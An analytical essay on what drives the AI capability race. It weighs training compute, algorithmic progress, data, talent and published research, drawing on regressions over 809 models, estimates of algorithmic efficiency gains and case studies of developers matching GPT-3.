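# Compute access, partnerships and published research as drivers of the AI capability race

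## What would it mean for compute or for published research to drive the race?

A small number of companies compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China. The "frontier" means the most capable models at a given time and their developers. Each developer's progress, or even its expected progress, pushes the others to go faster, and this pressure is called race dynamics. Some people attribute it to computing power and the contracts that supply it, while others attribute it to published methods and public demonstrations, which show rivals what works. A developer deciding whether to publish a technique or hold back a model needs to know which explanation is right, because its choice will change everyone's pace if publications and demonstrations drive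 the race, but will change little if computing power does.

### The inputs to a model

Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train models, run experiments and serve users. Josh You's data note for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Training compute is a narrower measure, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

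Methods are the designs and procedures that turn compute into a capable model. The best-known example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that modern language models use. Algorithmic progress means that better methods reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute combines scale and efficiency in one measure by multiplying training compute by the gain from better methods. If this year's method is three times as efficient as last year's, 10 units of training compute equal 30 units by last year's standard.

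Data are the text, code and worked examples that a model learns from. Other models generate some of this data. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. About 800,000 examples were enough to give smaller models much of R1's reasoning ability.

Skilled people choose the experiments and make large training runs work. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays. When CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers, more of them named talent than compute as their main constraint. But the survey is older and covered AI researchers in general, so it is weak evidence about the frontier today.

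Compute moves between companies differently from the other inputs. Two developers can use the same method at once, but not the same chip. Diffusion is the spread of models, methods, code or data from one developer to others by any route, such as a paper, a researcher who changes employer, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers mostly buy compute, often through a compute partnership, in which a cloud or chip company supplies capacity and may also take a stake in the developer or rights to its models.

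### Three questions in one word

Saying that compute or published research "drives" the race could mean that it improves the best models, helps trailing developers catch up, or makes developers hurry. An input can matter a great deal for one of these and hardly at all for another.

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical developers. Alder has ten times Birch's compute, and both companies' compute grows fourfold a year. Alder's researchers also make its methods three times as efficient each year, so its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If Alder publishes everything immediately and Birch copies it immediately, Birch has a tenth of Alder's effective compute. At twelvefold growth, Birch takes about 11 months to reach Alder's current level (log 10 ÷ log 12 = 0.93 years). This is its lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it.

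If Alder stops publishing, Birch's methods fall a year behind. Birch's shortfall becomes 10 × 3 = 30, and its lag grows by five months, to about 16. Alder's models still arrive on the same dates, so publication had shortened the lag without advancing the frontier. Compute can do the reverse. If better chips double both companies' compute, Alder reaches each level of capability about three months sooner, and the lag stays the same.

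The example oversimplifies by assuming that Alder learns nothing from Birch. Real leaders read their rivals' papers, so publication can also advance the frontier.

How much the two companies hurry depends on what they think they would lose by waiting, which neither figure measures. Alder might spend four months testing a finished model when Birch is 16 months behind, but one month when Birch is 11 months behind. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model of this kind that Armstrong and co-authors published in 2016. In that model, higher safety standards slow a firm down, so each firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages its rivals to do the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants adjusted their choices to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind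 were more inclined to pick the unsafe option. This result fits the model, though a stylised game is quite different from a company's board making a decision.

### What "slowing the race" could mean

The word "slow" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean a later frontier, a longer lag, fewer contenders or less haste, and people who say they want a slower race often want only one of these.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mainly asks for the frontier to advance later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time on safety. Anthropic has since taken a small step of this sort on its own. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company delayed the main training run of its next flagship model by at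 least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued.

Amodei also wants a longer lag. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs restrictions on advanced chips going to China, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, so that a slowdown does not let China overtake. On their own, these measures hold back a follower without delaying the leader.

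A slowdown might reduce the number of contenders by accident. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' worry that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as others try to catch up. Fewer contenders would not necessarily race less hard. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a theoretical paper, derives that each developer races harder when there are more of them, but only by assuming that the industry's total hazard does not depend on the number of developers.

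Lengthening followers' lag may increase haste, if players who fall behind take more risks. In Gan's model, publication could reduce both. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added, so all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan grants that real releases fall well short of this, because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals read them too. The result is theoretical and uses illustrative numbers, so it is not a finding about actual companies, but it does show that helping followers need not speed everyone up.

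### Removing one input at a time

A claim that an input drives the race becomes testable when it specifies what would change, and by how many months, if that input were removed and the others stayed the same.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did roughly this for compute. Their yardstick is the time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. They write it as Y = F(AC), where C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better methods, so that AC is effective compute. They then assume that methods improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute spent on experiments:

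dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

With steady growth, this makes the growth rate of A proportional to the growth rate of E. Since F behaves like a power law, the growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they find that agents able to succeed at month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of about 48 months. They call the scenario primarily illustrative.

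The calculation also shows how hard it is to "hold the rest fixed". When compute slows in this model, methods slow with it, because researchers need compute to try out ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes the same point about policy, that restricting compute may slow the search for better methods. Compute therefore has a larger effect if methods can respond to it than if their path is assumed to be fixed. Either assumption is legitimate if it is stated. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not researchers' labour, limits the search for methods. Amodei claims that AI's growing ability to build its successors has been the main cause of much faster progress since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, AI labour matters more than the model allows, and the 48-month figure is less secure.

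The share of progress credited to compute also depends on the order in which the causes are removed. In the Alder example, compute grows fourfold and methods improve threefold in a year, which raises effective compute from 1 unit to 12, a gain of 11. If the growth in compute is removed first, Alder ends at 3, so compute seems to account for 9 of the 11 units, or 82%. If the progress in methods is removed first, Alder ends at 4, and removing the growth in compute then takes away only 3 more units, or 27% of the gain. Gan has the same problem in dividing the blame for haste between the prize for arriving early and the fact that each developer bears only part of the danger it creates. In the model's baseline, catastrophe is far more likely when developers race than when one rule binds them all. Removing the prize first eliminates more than 90% of that difference, but averaged over both orders,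 the prize accounts for 65%. Working in logarithms makes the order irrelevant in Alder's case, though not in every case.

Finally, developers may be able to make up lost time later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a developer that pauses while its stock of compute keeps growing, then resumes with more compute and reaches later milestones faster. In Gan's calibration, halving the share of compute that goes to research lengthens an assumed 18-month period of very rapid progress to only 22.1 months. Similarly, suppressing a paper delays progress only until somebody else finds the same thing, which may not take long.

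### The two views

If compute drives the race, methods can spread between developers without changing who leads. Epoch AI asks how a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up, and considers inventing better methods, copying the leader's, and training on the outputs of the leader's models, known as distillation. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader; if both gain equally, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Developers with more compute can run more experiments and probably hire the best people, so they are at least as likely to invent the next method. The leader can copy too, and even a follower that copied perfectly would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. Distillation does favour the follower, and Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it narrows the gap several times over, though not tenfold. Epoch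 AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

Using data on 809 models, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) reach a similar view in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attributing 80–90% of frontier performance to training compute. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) extend the argument to states and expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power. If all this is right, a paper that a developer withholds matters less to the race than its rivals' next data centre.

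On the other side, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that a leader who accelerates often speeds up its competitors too. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson's main example is a release without published methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), and disclosed little about how it had built it. The release showed that the approach could work at scale, and competitors redirected their efforts toward it. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Writing from inside the industry, Amodei (2026) makes a similar concession in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". On this view, keeping methods secret is not enough, because a release still reveals the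 most valuable fact, that the approach works, and restraint at the frontier would do more than secrecy to slow competitors.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Epoch AI mostly explains who leads, while Arbel and Tokson mostly explain how followers narrow the gap. Mertens and colleagues find both patterns in one dataset. Compute is the dominant factor at the frontier, while below it better methods, both shared and proprietary, sharply cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes that every developer can use efficiency gains, but notes that followers could slow substantially if frontier companies kept those gains to themselves. Arbel and Tokson accept that a sustainable lead may depend on chips, data centres and power. The remaining dispute is over how much diffusion favours followers over leaders, and whether leaders speed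 up when followers get close.

### Whether it is a race at all

Arbel and Tokson would reject the question as posed. They argue that a race has a finish line, and that AI has nothing like the Moon landing that ended the space race. Knowledge leaks, so a lead does not last. Users choose on cost and reliability as well as capability, so a lead may not bring much advantage either. Arbel and Tokson are criticizing the idea of a race between the United States and China, but others dislike the word too. Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026) is subtitled "The Race That Isn't One". Epoch AI also allows that developers might not all be racing toward the same thing.

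This seems right about finish lines, with one possible exception. An AI system able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, because returns to research usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would still be the bottleneck, but the question is open.

Race dynamics can arise without a finish line, however, if developers each expect to gain something by being ahead for a while and speed up when a rival gets close. That expectation can drive the race even if it is mistaken. Arbel and Tokson themselves describe how this could happen between states, with each side investing more because it believes it is in a race and the other taking that investment as proof that the race is real.

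## How much of the gain in frontier models comes from compute?

The most direct evidence on compute's share is the regression behind Mertens and colleagues' 80–90% figure. They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They calculated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. They then estimated how scores rise with compute, holding release period and developer constant.

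### The regression

A model that scores 50% has more room to improve than one that scores 90%. The regression therefore uses log-odds, ln(y/(1−y)), where y is the score after a correction for guessing. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. The equation is

ln(y/(1−y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε

Here β₀ is a constant and C is training compute, so β, estimated at 0.789, is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. The term δ has one value for each of three release periods and measures shared progress, meaning anything that helped developers in general get more out of the same compute. The term ν has one value for each major developer and measures that developer's lasting advantages, such as better data or fine-tuning, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". The remainder, ε, is specific to the model.

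Dividing δ by β expresses shared progress as an equivalent amount of compute. In the last period δ is 0.692 higher than in the first, and 10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5. A developer would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024 to reach the same score.

The same conversion gives large differences between developers. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 60 times as much. Some of this advantage may come from compute used by other models. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from synthetic data, and the usual count of training compute leaves out the larger model that generates such data. Learning from a larger model can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities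 with 3% of the compute. The estimates for frontier companies are also very imprecise. The central estimate for OpenAI's advantage is about tenfold, but the standard error is nearly as large as the coefficient, so the data are compatible with no advantage.

The 80–90% figure describes only the best models. It comes from dividing each top model's score among the terms of the equation. Compute accounts for 77% of the score of the best model in the first period and 88% in the last. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, while 47% is specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

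### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

Meta's Llama 2 70B was the best model of the first period, with a score of 30.2% and training compute of 10^23.9 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best of the last, with 84.6% and an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much. In log-odds the score rose from −0.84 to +1.70, a gain of 2.54. The regression coefficients divide it up as follows:

- Scale: 0.789 × (27.6 − 23.9) = +2.92
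- Shared progress: 0.692 − 0 = +0.69
- Developer effects (OpenAI minus Meta): 0.805 − 0.535 = +0.27
- Model effects (the remainder): 2.54 − 2.92 − 0.69 − 0.27 = −1.34

Scale alone would have produced a larger gain than the one observed. The negative remainder means GPT-4.5 scored worse than its compute predicted for an OpenAI model of that period, while Llama 2 70B scored better than its compute predicted for a Meta model.

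These terms add up in log-odds, so the order in which they are removed makes no difference. Removing the growth in compute would lower GPT-4.5's score from 85% to about 23%, below Llama 2 70B's score. Removing shared progress and OpenAI's advantage over Meta instead would lower it to about 68%.

The balance is very different for small models. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to pass 15% on the test was Google's Flan UL2, which took 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute. Its smaller scale lowered its score by 1.4 log-odds, but shared progress raised it by 0.7 and developer effects by 0.8.

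### How firm is the compute share?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 looks too high. Epoch AI, drawing partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, estimates that the model was trained on between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them had run at that speed for all 165 days, they would have performed 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, about a third of the estimate used in the regression.

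Real training runs are slower than the chips' peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training on similar chips reaches at most about 35% of peak. At that rate, GPT-4.5 used between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and compute at the frontier grew between 140-fold and 620-fold instead of 5,000-fold. With the coefficients unchanged, scale's contribution falls from 2.9 to between 1.7 and 2.2. Part or most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency also disappears, because the expected performance is lower for a model trained with less compute.

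The split also depends on the slope, β. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on only the larger half of the major developers' models, β was 0.467 instead of 0.789. If the lower slope applies to both Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, scale contributes 1.7, and shared progress and developer effects together contribute 1.5.

| Contribution to the gain (log-odds) | As published | With less compute for GPT-4.5 | With the coefficients for larger models |
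|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | +2.9 | +1.7 to +2.2 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Developer effects | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Model effects | −1.3 | −0.1 to −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Compute's share of the first three | 75% | 64–70% | 54% |

The last two columns are recalculated from the published coefficients. Rerunning the regression with a different compute figure for GPT-4.5 would also change those coefficients. The slope for larger models is estimated from only 61 models, and errors in their compute figures, including overestimates for the largest, would make it look flatter than it is. For the same reason, the two corrections should not simply be combined.

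The estimate of shared progress is even less stable, and too uncertain to support strong conclusions. The formula that gives 7.5-fold for the full sample gives about 2-fold for all 122 models from major developers and about 50-fold for the larger half of those models. In the full sample, all of the gain comes between the first and second periods and none between the second and third.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the estimated models. The best remaining model is DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2% and 10^25.8 FLOP, and scale contributes 1.5 to the gain. The other entries in that table do not add up to its printed total of 2.5, but the two scores imply a gain of about 1.8, so scale still accounts for most of it. On a separate mathematics benchmark, compute accounted for about three-quarters of the best model's score. It therefore seems fairly certain that compute was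 the largest single contributor in this period, but its exact share is uncertain.

### What every developer already knew

A regression of this kind can only explain differences between models. The transformer was already five years old at the start of the sample, and the major developers all built on it. Since they all had it throughout the sample, neither ν nor δ can capture its contribution. If a paper from 2020 had made everybody's compute ten times as useful, the constant β₀ would be 0.789 higher and every model would score better, but compute's estimated effect on the differences between models would be the same.

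The study shows that among developers who share a large stock of knowledge, compute is the biggest factor separating the best models from the rest. It is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had published anything.

Some of that shared knowledge may be included in β, the return to compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers with LSTMs, the older network design that transformers replaced. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so part of the benefit of adding compute depended on having the transformer.

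Most other methods did not behave like this. Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced components of a transformer one at a time, including its activation functions, normalisation and the optimiser that adjusts its parameters during training. Most of these components gave less than a twofold gain, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains.

The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data (Chinchilla scaling) gives a further 3.7-fold gain, and all the methods that do not depend on scale together give 2.6-fold. Multiplying these factors before rounding gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold over LSTMs. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes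 account for 88% of the total.

Developers had read about both of those innovations in published papers. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a developer still using LSTMs in 2023 would have done only as well as one using transformers with 1/352 of the compute. At the 4.1-fold annual growth in compute that they use, that developer would have been about four years behind. That probably overstates how much publication helped, because somebody else might have invented the transformer in the meantime. But the effect is large, and the regression on 809 models could not have detected it.

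The figure of 352 is uncertain because the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the result depends on extending two fitted lines across several orders of magnitude of compute. There is also much less research on LSTMs, so better tuning might have improved their results. The experiments could not include methods that companies have kept secret, so they cannot show that published methods mattered more than private ones. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the slope of compute during the period they studied, which is compatible with Gundlach's result because the switch to transformers was over by then.

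If methods help mainly at large scale, they favour developers with more compute, even when everyone can read about them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers at the compute frontier gained far more from the same innovations than small developers did. A published paper can therefore both speed up progress at the frontier and widen the gap between frontier developers and the rest.

### How fast do methods improve?

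Earlier work assumed that methods improved steadily and helped equally at every scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted such a model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the improvement in methods over 2014–2023 was equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. They attributed 60–95% of the performance gains to compute, which is similar to the later range, though the studies are not wholly independent because Neil Thompson of MIT co-authored all three.

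Ho and colleagues treated the transformer as a fixed gain of about sevenfold, or roughly 20% of all progress in methods on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues let the transformer's value grow with compute, which raises its share to 72%. Ho and colleagues had warned that their extrapolation ignored this kind of dependence on scale, and that they never observed a 22,000-fold gain directly.

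Another problem with the 2024 estimate is that it assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If those with better methods also have more compute, the two effects are hard to separate. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, accepts a criticism by Parker Whitfill of MIT that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower, and calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

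Better data may account for much of what these studies call algorithmic progress. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), researchers trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public data sets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, while switching recipes over the same period was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and careful data selection may matter less for large models. The researchers also think the main value of better recipes was to make large amounts of compute usable at all, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which a small-scale comparison cannot measure.

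At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60-fold per year by tracking the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute. That figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels. It also measures how quickly the compute needed for a level falls after a model first reaches it, which may differ from how quickly better methods advance the frontier.

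| Source | Efficiency gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.6-fold | Public recipes and data, small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Known methods compared with LSTMs, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5-fold (from 7.5-fold overall) | Shared progress, early 2023 to late 2024 |
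| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% interval: 2 to 50) | Best guess for all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | about 60-fold | Cheapest model at each capability level |

Agreement between such estimates can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three well-known estimates with halving times of six to eight months and points out that two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one. Gundlach and colleagues show that even a single sequence of models can have different rates of progress depending on the baseline. Modern mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, gain about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. Their advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant twofold, so against that baseline they show no progress.

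### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the largest omission from the regression. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because the data do not cover the compute these models use while working on an answer. When they included them, scale remained the largest factor at the frontier, but its share fell.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o, a conventional model, would have needed around ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1, an early reasoning model, on three science and mathematics benchmarks. The move to reasoning models was therefore worth about as much as all the shared progress in the regression, though long reasoning helps most on benchmarks like these. It also made each answer considerably more expensive.

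Later models weakened the link between capability and the size of the final training run. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Edelman, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI built GPT-5 by putting more effort into post-training on a smaller model. Post-training comes after a model has learned to predict text and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training and reinforcement learning on a single base model, GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its index of frontier capabilities rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

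Compute is still important, since reinforcement learning and long reasoning both use a lot of it. As with the transformer, a new method made it worthwhile to use compute in a way that had brought little benefit before. But an equation with one term for training compute and another for methods describes the models of 2026 less well than those of 2023. Epoch AI explains that developers have released too little data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend. It describes its tenfold annual figure, which tries to include post-training, as a guess.

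### Compute as an input to research

Developers also use compute to find better methods, so some of the gain that a regression attributes to methods is an indirect effect of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. About $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released, and the other 90% went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The estimate relies on financial documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year ended, and on an assumption about how the company spreads research costs over several years.

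Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a long final run does.

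The share of GPT-5's gains credited to compute depends on whether one counts only the final training run or all the compute used in development. Its final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, which suggests that the gains came from better methods. But GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall, since Edelman and colleagues cite projections that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for all compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before, so the 2024 split may no longer hold.

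How much compute matters for finding better methods depends on whether researchers can substitute for it. If clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments, a developer short of compute can hire more people, but that will not help if every promising idea needs a large test. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale.

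*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. It measures this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more of one can largely replace the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

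Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily compute and researchers can replace each other depends on how they measure compute. Over the decade they studied, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies shifted so strongly towards it that the estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, was 2.58, which makes the two highly substitutable. But the models that researchers wanted to improve were also growing, so each experiment near the frontier required more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

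The second version seems closer to what Paino describes, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of possible frontier experiments constant, and they say the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The 27 observations, one for each company and year, are too few to show which version is right.

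Newer theoretical work has not settled the question either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats researchers' labour, experimental compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets aside the bottlenecks in experimental and training compute and leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

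If experiments and researchers are complements, compute accounts for more of the gain than any regression on final training runs can show. Publication would then save other developers a good deal of compute, because they no longer have to run the experiments whose results a paper reports.

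## What let other developers match GPT-3?

Efforts to match GPT-3 are the best-documented case of developers learning from one another's papers. OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It offered access through an online service but never released the parameters, so anyone who wanted their own version had to train one. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* gives the most detailed account of how developers did this. The researcher Ben Cottier worked on it for roughly 500 hours, mostly between April and August 2022.

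Cottier wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Seven of the nine were "GPT-3-like", which roughly means their developers used at least 10²³ FLOP to train them to predict text. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. He gave 90% intervals for most of his estimates, and many of them span a factor of ten.

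### Who caught up, and when

| Model | Developer | Finished training | Made public | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 (a guess) | May 2020 | – |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, a Chinese technology company | July 2021 | October 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
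| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | September 2021 | December 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | April 2022 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, an independent research collective | January 2022 | February 2022 | Worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar |

Cottier reports that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, and that the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. However, the first figure runs to the end of training and the second to publication. The end of training is the better measure of what a developer could do, and by that measure the gaps are 7 and about 20 months. DeepMind waited a year to publish Gopher, so the gaps to publication are 19 and 23 months.

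GPT-3 was also easier to match than the 23-month gap suggests. AI21 Labs, which had raised about $34.5 million, trained a similar model in roughly a year. That model did not count as a copy because AI21 Labs had changed the design, as had nearly every other developer that trained a GPT-3-like model before Meta. Developers had little reason to make an exact copy when a variation could perform better, serve another language or earn more attention. Cottier found no case of anyone leaking or stealing a model of this kind.

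### Compute and expertise

Cottier ranked access to compute as the main obstacle to matching GPT-3, and expertise in training large models as the second. He was 85% confident that only AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included one, had publicly produced a GPT-3-like model in the two years after OpenAI's paper.

| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
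| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips explain much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, while Meta used the A100, which cost about the same to rent in 2022 and which Cottier considers up to six times as efficient. That figure is generous, because the A100's peak speed is only 2.5 times as high and the rest of the gain comes from its larger memory, which lets a model fit on fewer chips. Other factors, including better software and cheaper access to hardware, account for the remaining 1.2-fold to 2.8-fold reduction, depending on which efficiency figure is right.

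Expertise can partly make up for a lack of money. Cottier writes a project's compute budget, B, as

B = K × Q × P × D ÷ U

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and P is the price of renting the compute for one operation. D is the fraction of that price the developer pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' peak speed the developer achieves. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute of the final run, so it rises with every experiment and failed attempt.

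For GPT-3, Q × P was about $0.8 million at 2022 prices. A leading company that owns its chips (D = 0.3), runs them at half their peak speed (U = 0.5) and uses as much compute on experiments as on the final run (K = 2) would spend about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents chips at a discount (D = 0.63), reaches 30% of peak speed (U = 0.3) and needs five times the final run's compute in total (K = 5) would spend about $8.6 million. Skill accounts for a fourfold difference (through K and U) and owning the chips for a twofold difference. Cottier concludes that $10 million would have been enough for four people with two years' combined experience of training billion-parameter models, whereas only the top three to seven AI companies could have done it for $2 million. He calls the model simplistic, and the values of K, D and U are rough.

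His evidence that expertise came second is weaker. He estimated that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on labour (90% interval 3 to 81), but he counted only salaries. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) included equity, taxes and benefits, and put research staff at 29–49% of the development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and OPT-175B. On those figures, hardware and energy cost between 1 and 2.4 times as much as staff. Salaries are also a poor measure of how hard it is to find people who can do the work. Every successful team had at least ten members, except possibly BLOOM, an open collaboration.

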